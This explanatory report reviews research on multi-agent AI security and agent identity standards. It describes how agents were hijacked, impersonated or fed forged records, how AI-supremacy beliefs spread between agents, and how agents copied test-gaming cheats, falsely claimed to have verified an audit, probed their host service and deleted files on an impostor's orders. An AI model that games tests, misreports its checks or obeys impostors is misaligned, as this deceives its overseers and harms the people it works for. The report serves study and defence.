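*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. The agents started on a normal research task, and then one of them received an instruction designed to cause an explosion. That agent could not normally operate the laboratory robot, so the attack generally had to travel through other agents. Without a defence, the laboratory avoided the explosion in 76.7% of runs.

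The most effective defence raised that figure to 90%. It gave each agent a false memory of having received a malicious request, refused it and warned the other agents. General safety instructions raised the figure to about 87%. But the defences tended to make agents less willing to carry out unusual but harmless requests. An operator who counted only the attacks stopped would not notice this effect.

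Newer models appear to be harder to infect. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread, with instructions for spreading it. A language model refined those instructions over many rounds to make them more contagious. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file at the end.

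When all the agents could message one another, a belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. Infected agents rarely did anything seriously harmful, though in one of 20 trials with Gemini 3 Flash they probed the cloud service that hosted them. Beliefs spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent and relied on it to infect the rest.

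Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested whether a belief could survive without continuous contact. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and lost their conversation history afterwards, so only what they had written to their files remained. If an infected agent passes the belief on with probability *p* at each meeting, an outbreak tends to grow when

number of other agents each one meets > 1/*p*

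With *p* at 0.2, for example, each infected agent would have to meet more than five others. Some beliefs survived ten successive transfers, but many became diluted as each agent restated them in its own words. The most durable ones included orders to copy the text exactly. Clearing a hijacked agent's conversation is not enough to restore it, because the instructions may still be in its files.

The simplest defence, a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions, worked best and gave almost complete protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the risk as "real but currently limited". However, they created the ideas themselves and warned agents about that specific danger, so the protection may not extend to an attacker who words the message to fit an ordinary task.

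### Misconduct without an attacker

Somebody wrote the hostile instructions in all these cases, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents can also begin to break their rules after seeing another agent do so, even if nobody tells them to. The study includes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent would submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a cheating agent would write code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

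Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and team agents had no one to copy, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one line in which only the teams were told that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty.

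Detecting the cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked much better if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

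Vaid offers two explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed how many agents copied the same code. The record also shows agents how to cheat, because it includes a program that passes a test no correct program can pass. That would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. The two effects probably work together.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. After a single cheater was planted, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating persisted more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that began with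 an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%). Conversation history can therefore preserve misconduct as well as instructions inserted by an attacker.

Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for related models or other settings. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

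An orchestrator would struggle to tell this kind of drift from hijacking. In both cases the right agent, with the right key and its original instructions, starts doing something its operator forbade. Comparing each turn with the original task might not help, because a cheating agent is still working on the problem it was given. An attacker could also cause the drift by planting one bad piece of work in a shared record. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An investigator who searched those records for hostile instructions would have found only a teammate's code and, in many cases, the word "accepted".

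## Do agents notice an impostor or a hijacked peer unaided?

Without a credential check or a monitor, an orchestrator can judge another agent only by its messages. The orchestrator's model may still detect that something is wrong with them. This seldom happened in Bappy and colleagues' pipeline, and several later studies have looked more closely at how models respond to a name, label, request or report from another agent.

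### Asking a model its name

The simplest test is to ask an agent which model it runs on, but a wrong answer is weak evidence of a substitution. A model answers from its training and its instructions, and either can mislead it. Tian found in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and suggests that text from the best-known laboratories dominates the data used to fine-tune other companies' models. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial questioning and found that most models that named another developer chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

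Some models are better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 trials. None gave its exact model name, so the answers would not have revealed a switch to a cheaper model in the same family.

A correct answer doesn't prove much either, because whoever runs a substitute can tell it what to say. When Tian gave substitute models the kind of instructions a dishonest relay might use, every one claimed to be the expected model.

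### Display names and false witnesses

People can also fool agents by changing the name on an account. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to mislead agents that had memory, email, chat accounts and control of a computer. One agent, running on Kimi K2.5, refused a researcher's requests for sensitive information. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the agent's owner. In the same channel, the agent saw that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused again.

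The researcher next opened a private channel under the false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. It followed the researcher's orders to delete the files that held its memory and settings and to reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions so that it can check the ID in any channel. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

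Two other agents in the study, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, were more suspicious. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and to have lost control of the owner's accounts to an impostor. Both agents refused to cooperate. They then messaged the owner's Discord account to check that it was genuine, but an impostor controlling the account would also have confirmed this. Each agent took the other's agreement as further evidence, although both were relying on the same account. Their conclusion was correct only because the account had not been stolen.

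*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points to another case from the study, in which an agent "double-checked" before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. Commercial assistants have made similar mistakes. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that forged sender names deceived ChatGPT and Claude when they were connected to email.

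An agent that checks a request with other agents can still be fooled if the attacker controls those agents too. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and models of the GPT-5 class. The testers registered three fake agents with official-sounding names. All three contacted each victim about an invented audit, and each named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Many victims complied. One disclosed whom it had been messaging, with summaries and timestamps, and another added the attackers' text to its own instructions. One agent said that it had already verified the audit, but the logs contained no record of a check.

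Some agents refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential." Microsoft Research doesn't report how many refused or which models they used. It also notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled in networks of agents. Both the model and the setting differed, so this doesn't show whether newer models are safer among other agents.

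Agents can help each other when they have independent information. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher separately asked the two Claude agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When they later discussed the requests, the agent that had refused recognised the pattern and warned the other, which decided to refuse such requests in future. The warning was useful because each agent had dealt with the researcher directly, whereas a second opinion did not help in the case of the supposedly stolen account.

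### How labels shift trust

An orchestrator may see a label on each agent that names its model or describes the model as top-tier or cheaper. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false labels lead orchestrators to trust the wrong agent. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator could consult four agents. Three served the user, and the fourth ignored a danger, followed an attacker's plan or tried to gain more authority. The orchestrator couldn't change any files itself, so the fourth agent could do damage only if the orchestrator gave it work or another agent followed its advice.

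The researchers labeled the models correctly in some tasks. In others, they swapped model names, presented cheaper models as top-tier ones or the reverse, or presented models from other families as members of the orchestrator's own family or the reverse. They tested a stronger and a cheaper orchestrator from each of four families: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Kimi K3 and K2.6, GLM-5.2 and 4.7, and MiniMax M3 and M2.5. The table gives averages for all eight orchestrators in one coding framework.

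| False label | What happened | With true labels | With false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Orchestrator received the risky answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Model family | Orchestrator gave the risky agent work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Model family | Risky answer determined what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | Orchestrator gave the risky agent work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | Orchestrator called the risky agent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
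| Tier | Risky agent carried out the work | 14.6% | 18.5% |

False labels strongly affected whom the orchestrator consulted, but had less effect on what the system finally did. Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels alone, but some of the difference could come from the models, because each task used only one of four sets of models, and in the paper's examples the set changes along with the label. Running every task twice and changing only the label would remove this doubt.

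Orchestrators also often stayed with the risky agent after another agent had contradicted it, following its advice or letting it act in an average of 72.0% of these cases. The average covers 16 combinations of orchestrator and framework, and an AI judge rated the runs. In the main framework, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed with the risky agent 48.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 75.1%, but the stronger MiniMax model did no better than the cheaper one. Kimi K2.6 stayed with the risky agent every time, yet the two Kimi models' runs ended with the least damage, so trusting the risky agent didn't always lead to harm. When orchestrators could choose how many agents to consult, they received no contradicting evidence in 73.2% of tasks.

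The model family of the agent that contradicted the risky one also mattered. When all four agents had answered, orchestrators still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks if the correction came from the same model family, compared with 3.3% if it came from another. A reviewer from a different family may therefore be more useful, though the paper doesn't establish why.

Mao and colleagues then tried two ways of handling labels with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores across three frameworks but worsened the final harm score in two of them. Proving that the labels were genuine worsened the final harm score in all three, although in one by only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. A genuine label shows which model an agent runs on, but the agent can still have a harmful goal.

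### Do models obey agents more readily than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, reported that models accept requests from another agent that they refuse from a user. They tested 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model could run commands on a computer, and the researchers tried to make it install malware. The request succeeded against 17 models when it came from a user, 15 when it came from a document the model retrieved, and all 18 when it came from another agent that had read such a document.

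A model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once in up to 18 attempts, so these figures don't measure how often a typical attempt succeeds. Still, one prompt worked on all 18 models in the agent version, and the best prompt in the document version worked on about 14.

The evidence that models place special trust in other agents is weaker than the totals suggest. Only Llama 4 resisted the user and then obeyed an agent. It also resisted the document. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B resisted the document too, but they had obeyed the user. The test also changed more than the sender. The user's message put obvious pressure on the model, whereas the second agent received a plain command and had no role except to carry out the first agent's instructions. A model might have obeyed the same plain command from a person.

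In one follow-up test, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only for testing network connections. Attacks through users and documents still worked, but attacks through another agent failed because the second agent used only the network address and ignored the rest of the request. Attacks through another agent worked again when the tool was more flexible.

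More recently, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias in how 24 models responded to requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. Rewriting each request so that the sender said it was an AI agent roughly doubled the odds of refusal. The same change raised the odds by 43% for sensitive requests that didn't affect anyone's power. More capable models showed a stronger bias against agents in the requests about power.

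These were single requests with the models' reasoning switched off, and the models gave advice instead of acting through tools. Martorell and colleagues point out that the finding also gives a dishonest agent a reason to pose as a person. They cite a study by El Yagoubi and colleagues (2026) in which models leaked more personal data to agents than to people, so the bias seems to depend on what the sender wants. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the sender's name made little difference to how often agents running on 16 models acted on requests that claimed authority.

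### When a weaker agent reads the evidence

An orchestrator may also receive a false report from an agent that has believed a forged document but is neither an impostor nor hijacked. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this with facts from 180 short fictional passages. For example, a passage might say that one character designed a treaty and another surveyed a road, and the question would be who designed the treaty. Because the stories were invented, a model couldn't answer from memory.

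The researchers first did a control run to check that an agent answered correctly when working alone with no forged files. They then added forged records that supported the wrong answer, without removing the genuine record. Each forgery had two clues that it was fake: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. An agent failed if it answered correctly in the control run but gave the forged answer after the forgeries were added.

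Wang and Mannby used two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and a simple framework of their own. Claude Opus 5 gave work to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave work to GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong in the tests the paper emphasises.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker agent reads them | Equally strong agent reads them |
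|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, several kinds of forgery | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Researchers' framework, repeated false claim | 0 of 540 | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

The last column shows that handing over the work did little harm when the other agent was just as capable. Part of the problem was that the weaker agent left details out of its reports. When Claude Opus 5 read the several forgeries itself, it noted the missing reference line in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96.

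However, strong models missed some forgeries. Reading alone, the Codex orchestrator accepted a false correction notice in 172 of 180 runs. Claude Code's orchestrator accepted the same notice in 31 runs, and in 175 after the researchers removed both clues. The paper's title overstates the result. In the test with several forgeries, Haiku alone failed 136 times and the full system failed 75 times, so the system was safer than its weakest agent.

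Newer models differed sharply in how often they accepted a wrong answer that another agent asserted without evidence. In a simulated version of the task, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never accepted it, and GPT-5.5 did 1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted it 38% of the time, compared with 43% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The four models that rarely or never accepted the bare assertion still accepted a forged document 91% to 100% of the time.

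Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted a false report when it came as a message from another agent, but accepted the same text when it came as the result of work they had delegated. A manufacturer's orchestrator would receive the credit company's report as the result of delegated work, so a model's resistance to false messages from other agents may not protect the orchestrator.

Wang and Mannby also had a misled agent report to one of five other models, which prepared the final answer. When the first agent was wrong, the second repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. The second agent had no other source, so even with excellent judgement it would have had little basis for noticing the error. When the researchers supplied the original passage, none of the five models made a mistake in 780 trials.

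A test with a commercial coding agent tried simpler remedies. Without a defence, the system failed in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the weaker agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between these two results is too small to show which remedy was better. When the orchestrator read the record itself, the system did not fail in any of 40 runs. In the supplier check, the manufacturer's orchestrator would have to fetch the accounts directly from the company register, because a hijacked agent could send forged accounts with its report.

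## How does an agent prove who it is to another agent?

Models are bad at identifying who sent them a message, so agents need proof of identity that ordinary software can check before a model reads the message. Most of the available proofs come from web security and company logins, which are much older than AI agents.

What these methods prove depends on what "the agent" means. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four kinds of identity: the trained model, the agent (its instructions, tools and credentials), the workload (one running copy of the program), and the authority a person or company has delegated to it. A key or certificate usually identifies a workload or its authority. The manufacturer would also like to know which model and instructions the credit company's agent uses, but a login doesn't reveal them.

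### A first meeting under A2A 1.0

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes how two agents can make contact for the first time. Suppose the manufacturer's orchestrator wants to send its first supplier check to the credit company's agent. The orchestrator fetches the Agent Card from the credit company's website over TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages. The server presents a certificate, which is a statement that a particular public key belongs to that domain, signed by an organisation the orchestrator already trusts (a certificate authority). The server then proves that it holds the matching private key, which an attacker who had only redirected the traffic to another machine could not do.

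TLS protects the connection, but the orchestrator may have received the card from a registry or saved it weeks ago. In both cases, the signature stays with the card, according to the *Card Signing* documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents.

To check a signature, the orchestrator's software first converts the card to canonical form, a single standard way of writing it. Two programs can store the same card with different field order or spacing, and these harmless differences would change the hash. A2A therefore requires the software to sort the fields by name, remove unnecessary spaces, and write numbers and text in a fixed style. The software also leaves out certain default values, and it omits the signatures because a signature can't cover itself.

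Next, the software needs the signer's public key. Each signature has a header that names the key and the signing algorithm, and may also give a web address for downloading the key. The orchestrator can download the key from that address or look it up in its own list of trusted keys. It then checks that the signature matches both the header and the canonical card.

Even if they match, the key may belong to the wrong party. An attacker can sign a forged card with a new key and give a web address where clients will find that key, and the card would pass every step so far. To reject the forgery, the orchestrator needs outside evidence that links the key to the credit company, such as a contract or a certificate from an authority it trusts. Ghumare describes this as a separate decision about whether the client is willing to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

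Finally, the orchestrator logs in. The card lists the accepted methods, which may include an API key, an OAuth token or a client certificate. The orchestrator obtains its credentials separately and sends them with every request, and the remote agent has to check them each time.

This login identifies the manufacturer to the credit company. To identify the credit company, the orchestrator relies mainly on the TLS certificate of the address listed in the card. If an attacker has replaced that address with one on their own domain, TLS will not help, because the attacker can get a genuine certificate for a domain they own. The signature protects the address against this kind of replacement.

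### A signature in miniature

A toy card shows how this protection works. It has only two fields and is already in canonical form:

`{"name":"checker","url":"credit.example"}`

In place of a real hash, we can add up the letters in the card, with a = 1, b = 2 and so on, and take the remainder after dividing by 33. The letters add up to 272, so the hash is 8.

The credit company's private key is 7. To sign the card, its software raises the hash to the seventh power and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33 (written "mod 33"):

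signature = 8⁷ mod 33 = 2

The public key is 3. Anyone can use it to recover the hash from the signature:

2³ mod 33 = 8

This matches the card, so the signature is valid. If an attacker changes the "i" in "credit" to an "l", so that tasks go to `credlt.example`, the letters add up to 275 and the hash becomes 11. The signature still gives 8, so the check fails. The attacker would need a new signature that gives 11, and producing one requires the private key.

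With numbers this small, an attacker could try all 33 possible signatures, but real keys are far too long for that. The toy hash is also too weak, because swapping two letters leaves the total unchanged, whereas a real hash would change completely.

The toy uses the same arithmetic as RSA, a widely used signature method. The A2A specification gives one RSA algorithm and one elliptic-curve algorithm as examples for signing cards. Matthew Prince advised people to treat both families of algorithms as affected by the weaknesses announced in December 2026.

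### What A2A requires and what it leaves optional

An agent can follow A2A's rules without ever signing its card:

| Step | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Publish an Agent Card | Required |
| Encrypt connections in production | Required |
| Check the remote server's TLS certificate | Recommended |
| Sign the card | Optional |
| Check at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Keep a list of trusted keys | Optional |
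| Avoid expired or revoked keys when checking a signature | Required |
| Authenticate every incoming request | Required, according to the login rules the agent has declared |

The last requirement is weaker than it looks, because the card's field for login requirements is itself optional.

A client that accepts both signed and unsigned cards gains little from checking signatures, since an attacker can remove the signature from a forged card. AG2 therefore rejects every unsigned card once a developer turns checking on, but signing and checking are both off by default. The developer also has to list the acceptable algorithms, so that an attacker cannot use a forged card to make the client check with a weaker one.

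A check can fail because of an honest mistake. AG2 gives the same error message for an altered card, an unexpected key and a forbidden algorithm, so the operator can't tell whether an attack has occurred. Mistakes in cards are common. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that published an Agent Card, but a client that followed the standard could read only ten of the cards. Those errors are in the card's format, so they stop a client before it checks the signature.

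A valid signature from the right company shows only that nobody has altered the card since the company signed it. The signature doesn't cover the model running at the agent's address or the messages that follow, so the card of a dishonest or hijacked agent would still pass the signature check.

### Certificates, tokens and workload identities

In ordinary TLS only the server has to present a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, so each side proves that it holds a particular private key before any task begins. This suits two companies that know in advance which certificates to expect, but somebody has to issue the certificates and replace them before they expire.

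OAuth handles permissions. For example, it lets people connect an app to their calendar without giving the app their password. An authorization server issues the app a token that is valid for a limited time and for certain actions, known as scopes. The credit company's agent might receive a token that lets it read the company register but not change it.

Many OAuth tokens, like the tokens exposed on Moltbook, work for anyone who has a copy. A safer design binds the token to the agent's key pair by including a hash of the public key in the token. The agent then has to prove with each request that it holds the matching private key. Someone who steals only the token can't use it, but an attacker who controls the agent's machine may be able to use both the token and the private key. A hijacked agent will use both on the attacker's behalf.

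Companies also run many programs that start and stop within minutes, too many for anyone to give each one a password by hand. SPIFFE is a framework for automatically giving these programs, called workloads, an identity. Software called SPIRE checks properties of a running program, such as where it is running, and then issues it a short-lived certificate or token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE that addresses the same problem across different systems. Minutes of the group's July 2026 meeting describe a credential that contains a workload's identity and binds a key to it.

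Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature way to authenticate agents, but point out that it "authenticates the container and not the content". SPIRE can confirm that the credit company's approved program is running, but it can't predict what the program's model will write next.

Many companies don't even use these established tools. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. If ten agents share one key, nobody can tell from the key which of them made a request, and cancelling the key locks out all ten.

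### Red Hat's design

*Who's really calling?* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes a design that combines these pieces and is meant to tie each Agent Card to the program allowed to serve it. The design is for Kagenti, an open-source tool that manages agents on Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines.

Every agent runs under a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. Kagenti derives each agent's expected identity from the account's name and the part of the system where the agent runs. When an agent starts, a helper program obtains a certificate from SPIRE and signs the agent's card with the matching private key. The signature includes the full certificate chain, so Kagenti doesn't have to look for the public key elsewhere. Kagenti checks that the chain leads back to a trusted authority, reads the identity from the certificate,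 and compares it with the identity approved for that card.

This stops an impostor from passing as another agent by copying its card exactly, at least inside one system. The impostor could sign the copy with its own valid certificate, but that certificate would contain the wrong identity.

An operator can choose what happens after a mismatch. In audit mode, Kagenti records a warning and continues to trust the card. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and can cut the agent off from most network traffic. Audit mode lets a company find its own configuration mistakes before it switches to strict mode, but until then an impostor will only set off a warning.

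The check would still miss some substitutions. If an attacker took over the process that builds and installs the company's software, they could put an altered card into a genuine agent, and the identities would match. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, made when the software is built, to address this. The check also couldn't detect one agent serving another's card if both ran under the same service account, because they would share an identity.

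The design is a work in progress, and Red Hat reports no tests of it against attackers. It also depends on an authority that every party trusts. That is easy to arrange within one company, but here the manufacturer would first have to agree to accept certificates from the credit company's authority. Ko and colleagues' warning about rival firms that share no authority applies here.

### Keeping an identity through a long task

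Two agents' first exchange may take less than a second, but their task can last for days. During that time, requests fail, tokens expire, and companies revoke keys.

Retries are the simplest case. Under A2A, the orchestrator resends its credentials with each attempt, so the remote agent can recheck them. If the orchestrator also rechecks the server's certificate each time it connects, an impostor can't take over just by answering a repeated call, as one could in the runs that Bappy and colleagues examined. The orchestrator must also keep using the address from the card it verified, because falling back on any program that answers in the right format would undo this protection.

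An agent needs a new token if its task outlasts the current one. The issuer can refuse to renew the token if the agent has lost its permission. Renewal doesn't reveal hijacking, because a hijacked agent can renew its token in the normal way.

An agent may also discover partway through a task that it needs more authority. A2A lets it pause the task and ask the client for approval or a credential. If the client is an agent working for someone else, it can pass the request up the chain. The A2A specification recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that asked for it, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read it. Ghumare adds that an agent must not assume permission given during one pause covers later messages.

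Revocation means cancelling a key or certificate before it expires. A2A forbids clients from using a revoked key to verify a card's signature, but its rules on card signatures do not define how a client learns that a key has been revoked. A client that saves a card and never checks again will not learn that its key was later revoked.

Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage when revocations spread slowly. If thieves steal keys at random moments and can't renew the certificates, they get 12 hours of use on average from a certificate that lasts one day, and three and a half days from one that lasts a week. But shorter lifetimes mean agents must renew more often, and an honest agent will stop working if the renewal service is down for too long.

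### Agents that start other agents

In long tasks, agents often start other agents. The credit company's orchestrator might start one agent to search the company register and another to read the accounts. Anyone who deals with the second agent needs to know who started it and whether it has more authority than its parent could give.

Several people have sent the IETF proposals for how agents could prove their identity to each other. These are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless renewed or replaced. According to the IETF's notice on one of them, such drafts have "no formal standing" in its standards process.

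Trujillo (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, builds on ordinary certificates. A company keeps a registry of approved agents. Each entry lists the agent's maximum scopes and the agents it may start, and two parties with different keys have to sign it. When a parent wants to start a child, it asks the registry, which checks that:

- the parent's certificate allows it to start that child
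- the child is still registered and nobody has revoked it
- the company's current policy also permits the child
- the parent itself holds every scope it requests for the child
- the parent has not reached its limit on children, and the child is not already running

If any check fails, the registry refuses and records the refusal. Otherwise it issues the child's certificate. The fourth check means that authority can only stay the same or shrink along a chain. If Sₙ is the set of scopes held by the *n*th agent, then

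S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ S₃ ⊇ …

where ⊇ means "contains all of". A parent that may read and write data can start a child that may only read it, but cannot start one with administrator rights.

The registry also writes the parent's identity into the child's certificate. Otherwise a child could name a more powerful parent and have its scopes checked against that parent's limit. Agents can never issue certificates, because a hijacked parent could then create children without any of the five checks.

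These rules block some legitimate retries. If the registry issues a certificate but its reply gets lost, a second request for the same child would fail, because the registry must refuse to start an agent that already has a valid certificate. The parent would have to get the first certificate revoked or wait for it to expire.

*OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes an identity provider that registers each agent's public key. To check an agent, another party gets a random challenge from the provider, asks the agent to sign it, and compares the agent's key with the registered one. The draft also defines a portable credential with two signatures, one of them post-quantum, so a forger would have to break both signature methods.

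In Fane's draft, an agent's identifier consists of a prefix and eight characters from the hash of its public key. That allows about 4.3 billion identifiers, but with about 77,000 agents there is an even chance that two share one. Software should therefore compare the whole key, as the draft's own check does.

The two drafts differ on most of the points that matter during a long task:

| | Trujillo | Fane |
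|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests | The registry accepts the one-time number in each request to start an agent only once | Each challenge works once and expires after five minutes |
| Expiry | Certificates last at most seven days, and preferably no more than one | Login tokens last one hour |
| Revocation | The registry publishes a list of revoked certificates | The provider can suspend an agent temporarily or revoke it permanently |
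| Delegation | The registry checks every new child against its parent's limits | The receiving agent checks the sender's signature, trust score and permission to delegate |

Trujillo explicitly does not address agents' behaviour. A hijacked parent could still misuse its own scopes and start any child on its list. The company could at least prevent it from starting more children by changing its policy, without replacing the parent's certificate.

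Fane tries to account for behaviour with a trust score between 0 and 1. The provider computes it from nine weighted factors, such as successful signature checks (25%), active security alerts (15%) and unusual behaviour (3%). These weights make the score poor at detecting hijacking. An agent that scored zero on both alerts and unusual behaviour, but was perfect otherwise, would total 1 − 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.82. This would put it in the top band, where agents are eligible for financial operations.

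Under the draft, the provider also deducts points when an agent attempts something outside its declared capabilities, and it can suspend an agent whose behaviour has changed. But a hijacked credit agent that wrote a false report would be using only its declared capabilities.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft whose authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, addresses the narrower problem that agents can appear faster than administrators can register them with every outside service. Under the proposal, a service establishes trust once with the platform that runs the agents. The platform then signs a statement naming each agent, and the service exchanges the statement for an OAuth token, even if it has never seen that agent before. The platform never reuses an agent's identifier, so a new agent cannot inherit an old one's access. The draft covers agents acting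 on their own behalf and leaves delegation to other mechanisms. The design also concentrates risk, because an attacker who obtained the platform's signing key could vouch for any agent.

All these systems need good records for when prevention fails. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) note in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, another individual draft, that existing logs often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what to whom. An investigator might find that an agent opened a file but not be able to tell which agent asked it to.

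### Where the standards bodies stand

As of late 2026, no standards body has finished a standard that covers an agent's identity from its first login through a chain of delegation. NIST is still consulting. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to adapt existing identity and access systems to agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk on NIST's next steps. NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in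 October.

In July, a draft on workload credentials from the IETF's WIMSE working group was in its final round of comments within the group, and its authors hoped to finish before the November meeting in San Francisco. WIMSE has also adopted AIMS, a proposed architecture for managing agents' identities, according to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026). In April, Otsuka and colleagues had described AIMS as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. Adoption gives the draft more weight but does not make it a standard.

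The group responsible for OAuth held extra meetings in the autumn to examine whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) cautions that the group can discuss a proposal without accepting it. Two unrelated proposals are, confusingly, both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard OpenID Connect. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth.

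Participants have not agreed on the basic problem either. At an exploratory IETF session in July, organisers presented six ways agents might work together. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record one participant asking what the trust boundary really was, and another suggesting that the field's fragmentation might simply be early experimentation. After the November meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what identifying agents means for the people they act for. An identifier that lets every company recognise the same agent could also let those companies piece together what its user has been doing.

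### Do agents need a new identity system?

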